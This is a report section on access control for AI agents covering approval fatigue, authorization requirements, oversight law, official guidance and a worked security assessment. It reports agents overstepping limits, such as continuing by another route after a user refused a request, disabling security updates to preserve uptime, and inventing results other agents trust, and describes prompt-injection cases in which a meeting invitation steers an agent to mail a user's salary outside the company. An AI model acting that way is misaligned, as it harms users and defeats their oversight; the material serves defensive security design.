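Approval makes Omar accountable for a payment only if he considers it. NIST's Fisher and Galluzzo warn that frequent requests cause consent fatigue. They compare it to an attack in which a thief with a stolen password sends login requests to the owner's phone until the owner accepts one. When an agent asks too often, people learn to click "allow" to keep their work moving, and the log then records their approval of actions they never considered.

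Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approve nearly all permission requests. Anthropic first reported an approval rate of 93%, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) raises the figure to 97%. Most of the requests were probably for harmless commands, so these rates alone don't prove that users were careless.

Anthropic's controlled test is better evidence. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an employee would. Anthropic was also arguing for its automatic reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

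The automated reviewer may well be safer than a tired person, although in an earlier Anthropic test it missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorized. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. Automatic approval also makes accountability harder, because no person agreed to the action. A company could let software review routine requests and have people review the few that someone must answer for.

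In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, without trying to make the sample representative. They found that 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was 61% among developers who reviewed code carefully and 67% among the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 20% of the developers said they logged or audited their agents' actions, so for many of them, probably no one checked the actions after approval.

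Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Among those aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. Wu and colleagues suggest that heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more, but the gap remained after they adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who inspected line-by-line changes to code were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without close review. Having something concrete to check may help, but a survey can't show that it caused the difference.

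Approval requests often don't give people enough information to judge an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of the reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

### Fewer requests are not enough

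One remedy is to let people set rules in advance so that the agent asks less often. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. For some participants, every action needed their approval. For others, a model decided which actions needed it. The rest first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action, such as spending money.

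| Who decided when to ask | Requests per person | Out-of-task requests that people approved | Out-of-task actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, since every action needed approval | 18.0 | 40% | 60% |
| A model | 10.0 | 46% | 54% |
| The participant's own rules | 10.9 | 67% | 40% |

People who set their own rules received fewer requests but blocked fewer of the actions they hadn't asked for. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which mostly postponed the decision, and they usually approved the action when asked. The last group's 67% partly reflects who was asked, because participants who chose "never" didn't see those requests. But the final column includes the actions that "never" blocked, and the group still did worst.

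The figures depend on what counts as overreach. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Among participants asked to approve each action, 88% allowed the call. Excluding it lowers their average approval rate from 40% to 32%, which is still high for actions such as reading private messages. The size of the difference is uncertain because the simulation had no real consequences and Yan added participants to the last group after the random assignment.

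Refusing a request doesn't always stop the agent either. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one participant refused several requests, but the agent continued another way. The participant couldn't tell whether the agent still respected the limit. If Omar refuses to let the agent mail a contract, the company should record the outcome he meant to prevent, so the gateway also blocks the agent from copying the terms into a ticket that the supplier can read.

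### Approving a plan or approving each step

Approving a whole plan requires fewer decisions than approving each step. Fisher and Galluzzo mention approved "flight plans" as one way to reduce consent fatigue. People also seem to examine plans more critically. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual permission requests. But a user may reject a plan because it is a poor way to write the program, so the 39% doesn't measure how many dangerous plans people catch.

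Checking an agent's actions only at the end doesn't work well. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, had 48 people supervise agents and repair their mistakes. When the agent paused at points chosen to minimize the expected total time, people finished 13.5% faster than when they checked only at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred the pauses. The experiment didn't measure security, but a check at the end also comes too late to stop a payment. In an earlier study with eight people, one participant said that having to check every step would defeat the purpose of using an agent.

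Giving reviewers more detail about an agent's actions doesn't necessarily make their checks more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants missed small but important errors in a long list of an agent's steps. A new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster. It also made them more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate.

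| What Omar approves | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The plan | One decision, made before any work starts | Amounts and accounts may still be unknown |
| Every step | Each approval can cover exact details | Omar may stop reading |
| The result | Omar can see everything the agent did | Some actions can't be undone |

The company could combine the first two. Omar approves a plan to check 30 invoices and pay the correct ones, and the gateway refuses any type of action that isn't in the plan. The agent then reads the invoices and lists the payments, with the amount and bank account for each. Omar approves the list, and his phone signs a hash of the whole list. He makes two decisions instead of 30, and the second still covers the exact amount and account of every payment. If the agent later finds a 31st invoice, it has to ask him again.

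One false account can still go unnoticed in a list of 30 payments. Software should compare each account with the one on file and put any that differ at the top, so that Omar focuses on the payments whose details the invoice system can't confirm.

### What the law provides

If Omar approved the false payment, the record can prove it, but it doesn't determine whether he, the company or the agent's maker must cover the loss. The official rules that Surapani and colleagues review mainly concern records and oversight.

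The European Union's AI Act sets several such duties for systems it classifies as high-risk. As Surapani and colleagues summarize them:

- **Article 12** requires automatic recording of events, so that people can trace what the system did.
- **Article 13** requires information that lets the organization using the system interpret its output.
- **Article 14** requires that people can monitor the system, intervene and interrupt it.
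- **Article 19** requires providers to keep the logs.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force".

Many agents will fall outside them even then. Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, and the fields covered include employment, education and critical infrastructure. Within those fields, the Act exempts some systems that perform narrow or preparatory tasks without materially influencing a decision, unless they profile people. An agent that only pays suppliers probably wouldn't qualify as high-risk, while one that ranks job applicants might.

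For systems that do qualify, the Act requires results such as traceability but leaves the method open. It doesn't require a token naming both the person and the agent, or a hash-chained log, although either could help a company demonstrate compliance. Who must compensate a supplier for an agent's mistake depends on other law, such as the rules on contracts and liability, rather than on the four articles.

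Other rules and guidance add duties without making responsibility much clearer. Surapani and colleagues note that European data protection law, American health privacy law and the payment card industry's standard impose documentation or audit requirements, but assume a single application and a single transaction. Singapore's non-binding framework for agentic AI includes traceability and auditability.

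Organizations differ on whom they hold responsible when an agent does something unintended. Baron reports that 28% of respondents hold security or IT responsible, 25% the developers, and 18% the business or product owner. Only 6% hold the user who made the request responsible, and 15% are unsure.

A company can decide beforehand who has to explain what, though its decision wouldn't bind a court. The requester could answer for the task, the approver for the exact action, and the agent's named owner for its permissions and rules. In the supplier 118 case, Omar asked only for someone to deal with a complaint, and nobody approved the payment. The agent's owner would therefore have to explain why version 12 of the rules let the agent pay a new account without asking for approval.

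## Judging whether a deployment's access control holds

The company discovered the flaw in version 12 of its payment rules only after losing $1,200. An assessor, such as an auditor or a security manager, has to find such flaws before a thief does. This requires evidence of what the system actually refuses, because diagrams and product names describe only what it is supposed to refuse.

### Seven requirements

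Surapani and colleagues propose seven requirements for an agent's authorization, each based on a kind of failure they found in the literature. They don't claim the list is complete, and they don't number the requirements by importance.

| Requirement | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| R1 Attributability | The company can trace every action to a person through a verified chain of agents |
| R2 Explicit delegation | A record states the permitted operations, resources, recipients, time and purpose, and how far agents may pass the authority on |
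| R3 Attenuation | No agent passes on more authority than it received |
| R4 Aggregation bounds | The task limits what an agent may learn or disclose by combining sources |
| R5 Temporal validity | Authority ends when the task ends or changes, even if the token is still valid |
| R6 Runtime enforcement | A control outside the model can refuse or change each call before it runs |
| R7 Tamper-resistant audit | The records expose attempts to alter them and identify the person responsible |

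R4 is probably the least familiar. It covers facts that an agent can work out from several permitted sources, such as a supplier's discount from three years of invoices. It also covers pairs of tools that together disclose more than the task needs, such as reading contracts and sending mail. The company also forbids combining ticket editing with issuing payments, but R4 doesn't cover that pair because it leaks no information. R6 can cover that pair only if the control checks the agent's earlier actions as well as the current call.

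Surapani and colleagues also turn the requirements into eight questions to answer before launch, with evidence such as a policy file, a log excerpt or a test result. They think most deployments would do badly on two of them. One is whether any authorization depends on the model being truthful about its intent, which it shouldn't. The other is whether anything limits pairs of tools that together disclose too much.

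### What existing mechanisms cover

Surapani and colleagues rated ten families of mechanisms against each requirement. A rating of "complete" means only that a mechanism fully does what its designers intended, which may be a small part of the requirement. This table shows how many families received each rating.

| Requirement | Complete | Substantial | Partial | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Attributability | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
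| R2 Explicit delegation | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| R3 Attenuation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| R4 Aggregation bounds | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| R5 Temporal validity | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| R6 Runtime enforcement | 1 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| R7 Tamper-resistant audit | 0 | 2 | 1 | 7 |

The ratings are judgements about the sources in one review. Two of the authors rated all 70 combinations separately and at first disagreed on nine.

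Sandboxing has the "complete" rating for R6, but such a rating can be narrow. A sandbox can control every file and network connection an agent uses without being able to determine whether the user wanted a particular email sent.

Invocation-Bound Capability Tokens, a proposal in which each agent in a chain adds a signed, narrower grant to the token, has the widest coverage of any family. It rates "substantial" on five of the seven requirements, but the evidence for it consists of designs and prototypes. OAuth, which is used across the web, rates "substantial" on only two. If a vendor says its product meets most of the requirements, an assessor should therefore ask where it has run and for how long.

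Surapani and colleagues name R4 and R6 as the main gaps. No family rates above "partial" on R4. Some systems label data with its source and others record which results an action depended on, but none compares the total data an agent has gathered with what its task required. A company would discover only afterwards, from its logs, that an agent had gathered too much. Composition rules like Muruaga's can stop a listed pair of actions, but they don't measure how much the agent has learned either.

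Mechanisms for R6 exist, such as Progent and CaMeL, which both check calls before they run. But no standard specifies where the check belongs or requires every call to pass through one. The checks that companies commonly use establish that an agent may call a service, but not that a particular call serves the user's task. Surapani and colleagues consider this the most consequential gap because it arises where an agent's action is furthest from the person who authorized it.

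### Three configurations

The same review applies the requirements to three reference configurations. The first two follow published specifications and product documentation. The third is an illustration, because the reviewers found no documented system of that kind.

| Requirement | MCP with OAuth 2.1, one company | Amazon Bedrock Agents | Agents of two companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Attributability | Partial | Substantial | None |
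| R2 Explicit delegation | Substantial | Partial | None |
| R3 Attenuation | None | None | None |
| R4 Aggregation bounds | None | None | None |
| R5 Temporal validity | Substantial | Substantial | None |
| R6 Runtime enforcement | Substantial | Substantial | None |
| R7 Tamper-resistant audit | Partial | Substantial | None |

In the MCP configuration, the server checks the token and its scope on every request. Since July 2026, MCP has also let an agent start with a narrow scope and request more when a server refuses a call. In Bedrock, every call passes Amazon's permission check, and Amazon can attribute it to a verified role. Neither configuration passes along the identity of the person behind the request. In the third configuration, the two companies share no login server, policy vocabulary or logs.

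Surapani and colleagues say the common failures all occur because components pass each other a credential without identifying the task it was meant for. The best arrangement they can assemble today combines MCP's narrow scopes, Amazon's verified identities and logging, and a separate enforcement point that checks each call's details and history.

These ratings fit the verdict on R4 better than the verdict on R6. Attenuation is rated "none" in all three configurations, while runtime enforcement is rated "substantial" in two. An assessor whose deployment includes helper agents should treat R3 as a third main gap.

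The review suggests that a company with one agent and a fixed set of tools can start with R1, R6 and R7 and add the rest as the deployment grows. Delaying R3 makes sense, since a single agent has no helpers to pass authority to. But delaying R4 is poor advice, because the office agent had all its forbidden pairs while working alone for Omar.

### Where the check sits

A company may have an enforcement point but place it where the information it needs is unavailable. In another example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarize the week's meetings. One invitation contains text from an outsider that leads the agent to try to look up the user's salary and mail it outside the company.

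A control with enough information refuses both actions. The salary system is outside the task. Sending mail is too, and untrusted text led the agent to attempt it. The control can refuse both actions without recognizing the text as an attack, but all of this information is available to a control at few points in a deployment.

| Position of the check | Information it has | Information it lacks |
|---|---|---|
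| Beside the model | The proposed tool and values | Where the values came from, and any calls made by another route |
| Around the mail tool | The recipient | What the agent read earlier |
| At a gateway to the mail service | A valid token and an outside recipient | Whether the user asked for this message |
| In the host, with a record of sources | The task and the whole session | Calls that bypass the host |
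| Inside the mail service | Every call that arrives | Usually the task and the chain of agents |

A company therefore needs at least two checks, one in the host and one in the receiving service. The assessor can test the second by sending a forbidden request directly to the service.

### The five-country guidance

The guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners is the most detailed official document on the subject. CISA (2026), the US cyber security agency, announced it on May 1, 2026. Six agencies wrote it, two of them from the United States. It sorts the risks into five groups.

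| Group | Example from the guidance |
|---|---|
| Privilege | An email assistant can write to any inbox, although it serves one user |
| Design and configuration | The system checks permissions at start-up and keeps reusing the answer |
| Behaviour | An agent told to maximize uptime disables security updates to avoid restarts |
| Structural | One agent invents a result and other agents accept it as true |
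| Accountability | Several agents contribute to a wrong payment, and nobody can establish which one caused it |

Its confused-deputy example combines several of these. An organization gives a procurement agent broad access to finance, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Other agents come to trust the procurement agent's output. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. An assessor who reviewed that tool alone would have rated it harmless, so assessors should rate each tool by the permissions of the agent that uses it.

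The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend dozens of controls. The ones that matter most for access control are:

- a separate cryptographic identity for each agent, and a register of approved agents that the company regularly compares with the ones actually running
- credentials that expire when the job is done
- a central policy decision for every request
- separate roles for agents that coordinate, read and act
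- a ban on agents changing their own privileges
- rules set by people, not by the agent, about when a person must approve an action

The guidance doesn't rank its controls or define what counts as passing. Its suggestion that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes also looks weak, because this adds little protection if the agents all run on the same model.

The agencies write that gaps in current evaluation methods make reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible". This is a good reason to concentrate on the controls around the model, since a gateway with a fixed rule returns the same result for the same call every time.

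### OWASP's list and NIST's project

In December 2025, OWASP, a non-profit security community, published a list of the ten main risks for agents, which Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) introduced in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. The third is "Identity and Privilege Abuse". According to Resilient Cyber's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, OWASP defines it as exploiting trust and delegation to gain access, for example by manipulating delegation chains, inherited roles or an agent's context.

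*OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications*, by the security company Aikido, gives examples of what can go wrong, including login keys left in an agent's memory and delegation between agents without a limited scope. Its remedies are short-lived credentials, permissions limited to the task, separate identities and a policy check on every action, which correspond roughly to R1, R2, R3, R5 and R6. The examples are useful reminders, but an assessor still has to devise the tests.

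NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) takes a more practical approach by building example systems from commercial products and publishing guides to them. In the February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues proposed doing this for agents. They listed the standards they might use, including MCP, OAuth and SPIFFE, and asked for comments by April 2 on identification, authentication, authorization, auditing and prompt injection. The first phase would cover agents inside a company and leave out agents from untrusted outside sources.

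The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to a conference listing, Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NCCoE has released a summary of the comments and now accepts feedback continuously, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The page now uses "SI", for Super Intelligence, instead of "AI" for the same software agents, so it helps to search for both terms when looking for the project's documents.

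In the August blog post, NIST's Fisher and Galluzzo said the project's guides were still to come and the next post would cover principles for designing agent identity. For now, an assessor can cite NIST for good practice but has no NIST example system to compare a deployment with.

### The office agent, line by line

Suppose the company rebuilds the office agent and asks an outside assessor to approve it. The agent again has all eight permissions. Each request carries a token naming the user and the agent, and a gateway checks every call against the permissions of both. A helper agent reviews invoices. The gateway keeps a hash-chained log and sends the latest hash to an outside party every hour.

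The assessor uses a test supplier, a contract with invented terms and an outside mailbox that the company controls, so a failed test does no damage.

| Requirement | Evidence to request | What the assessor finds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Attributability | The person and task behind ten payments | The gateway log gives both for all ten | Pass |
| R2 Explicit delegation | The token used for one payment | It permits "issue payments", with no supplier, amount or task | Fail |
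| R3 Attenuation | The helper's token | It is a copy of the main agent's token, with all eight permissions | Fail |
| R4 Aggregation bounds | A session for Omar that reads the test contract and then mails the outside mailbox | The mail arrives with the contract's terms | Fail |
| R5 Temporal validity | A batch of 30 test payments, cancelled after the tenth | The gateway refuses new calls, but four queued payments still go out | Fail |
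| R6 Runtime enforcement | A forbidden payment, sent through the gateway and then directly to the payment server | The gateway refuses it, but the server accepts any call from the agent's machine | Fail |
| R7 Tamper-resistant audit | A copy of yesterday's log with one entry changed and the last five removed | The hash chain reveals the change, and the outside code reveals the removal | Pass |

For R1, the assessor should pick the ten payments from the payment system's records and then look for them in the gateway log, because a sample taken from the log would never include a payment that bypassed the gateway. The R6 test shows that such payments are possible, so the pass on R1 is provisional until the company has matched every payment to a log entry.

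Dana and Omar should also run ordinary tasks, because a gateway that refuses everything would pass every test in the table that requires a refusal. Surapani and colleagues say that studies almost never report how often a control refuses legitimate work.

The company wouldn't learn much from a score of two out of seven, or from six out of seven if the one failure were R6. The assessor should rank failures that undermine the other controls first, then those that could cause an irreversible loss.

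1. **Close the direct route to the payment server.** Until the company does this, anyone who can run code on the agent's machine can ignore every rule in the gateway. The server should also check the user's token itself.
2. **Remove the permissions to issue payments and to read and edit contracts.** This leaves the five permissions Dana has, which contain no forbidden pair. The agent can still prepare a list of payments for Omar to make. The change needs no new software, but on its own it wouldn't stop direct payments, because the server doesn't check permissions.
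3. **Give the helper a token that can only read invoices.**
4. **Return the payment permission only after further tests.** Each token should specify the amount and account, cancelling a task should stop queued payments, and the gateway should check the session's history.

After the third step, the assessor could approve the agent for a trial with its five remaining permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners might still object, since they recommend agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and this one reads the company's mail. The approval should lapse when the company adds a tool or changes a role.

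### Extend identity systems or replace them

The payment server failed because it trusted any call from one machine, a fault that a reviewer could have found in software written long before agents existed. The failure in the contract test happened even though every login was genuine and every permission was valid. People who disagree about how to secure agents are often thinking of different failures.

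NIST's Fisher and Galluzzo argue that today's identity standards are the foundation for securing agents. They say the common failures are old ones, such as shared passwords, long-lived keys and excessive access, and that companies can already issue narrow, short-lived tokens. They also point to newer specifications that build on these standards, such as AuthZEN, which gives programs a standard way to query an outside policy service about whether to allow an action. The Salesloft Drift breach, which began with stolen tokens, supports their case.

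Several industry groups broadly agree. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy summarizes two groups' responses to a request for information from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Cybersecurity Coalition called agentic AI an evolution and asked NIST to build on existing security standards, while the Better Identity Coalition wanted to start with identity. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) found that respondents to the same request agreed that NIST's digital identity guidelines are the foundation but are incomplete for agents. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) also reports wide agreement that security fundamentals still apply but need adapting.

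Critics think adapting existing systems won't be enough. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* uses the phrase "a new class of digital actors" to describe NIST's plan to adapt those systems, so calling agents a new kind of actor doesn't settle whether adaptation is enough. A reader commenting on NIST's blog post raises a sharper objection, arguing that agents are probabilistic and that permissions control what an agent can access but not what it does with that access. The false payment to supplier 118's impostor is an example. Omar and his agent were both entitled to issue payments, and a perfect identity system would have confirmed that.

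An agent has no job to lose if it misuses its access, so it lacks one deterrent that people have. Defenders of existing systems can reply that permissions never controlled how people used their access either, but they then partly concede that these systems relied on something besides permissions.

Narrower permissions leave less room for misuse. An agent whose token allows only a $1,200 payment to the account on file can do little except pay the right supplier. This works well for payments because software can compare the amount and account with an invoice, but no list of permissions can specify every sentence the agent may write in a letter to a supplier.

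Surapani and colleagues rate ordinary program credentials, OAuth and SPIFFE together as "substantial" on R1, R2 and R5, and "none" on the other four. The "none" for attenuation is a little harsh, since a company can configure an OAuth server to issue a narrower token at each handoff. But other systems have to provide checks on an agent's history, labels on data and tamper-resistant logs. These controls also depend on identity, because a gateway can't apply Omar's limits to a session unless it can establish that the session is his. Inside one company, then, it makes sense to keep the identity system and add these controls to it.

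The case for replacement is stronger when agents from different companies work together. Another commenter on the NIST post, writing for the company Hushmesh, points out that each agent depends on the operators, keys and policies of whoever runs it. A company that accepts the agent's requests has to trust all of these, and each agent that joins the task adds more. Hushmesh, which has worked on its own design for years, wants cryptographic links between agents, people, organizations and actions so that others can verify them.

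Such links could show who ran an agent and under whose authority, but not whether a partner's rules were sensible. They would also need wide adoption. Surapani and colleagues note that tool operators would bear much of the cost of stronger checks while other companies benefited, and that a similar split slowed the spread of web encryption certificates and email authentication. Extending OAuth has the same problem to a lesser degree, because many of those operators already run it. Booth and colleagues leave untrusted outside agents for possible later phases, so NIST's first example systems won't test either approach in the setting where existing standards are weakest.
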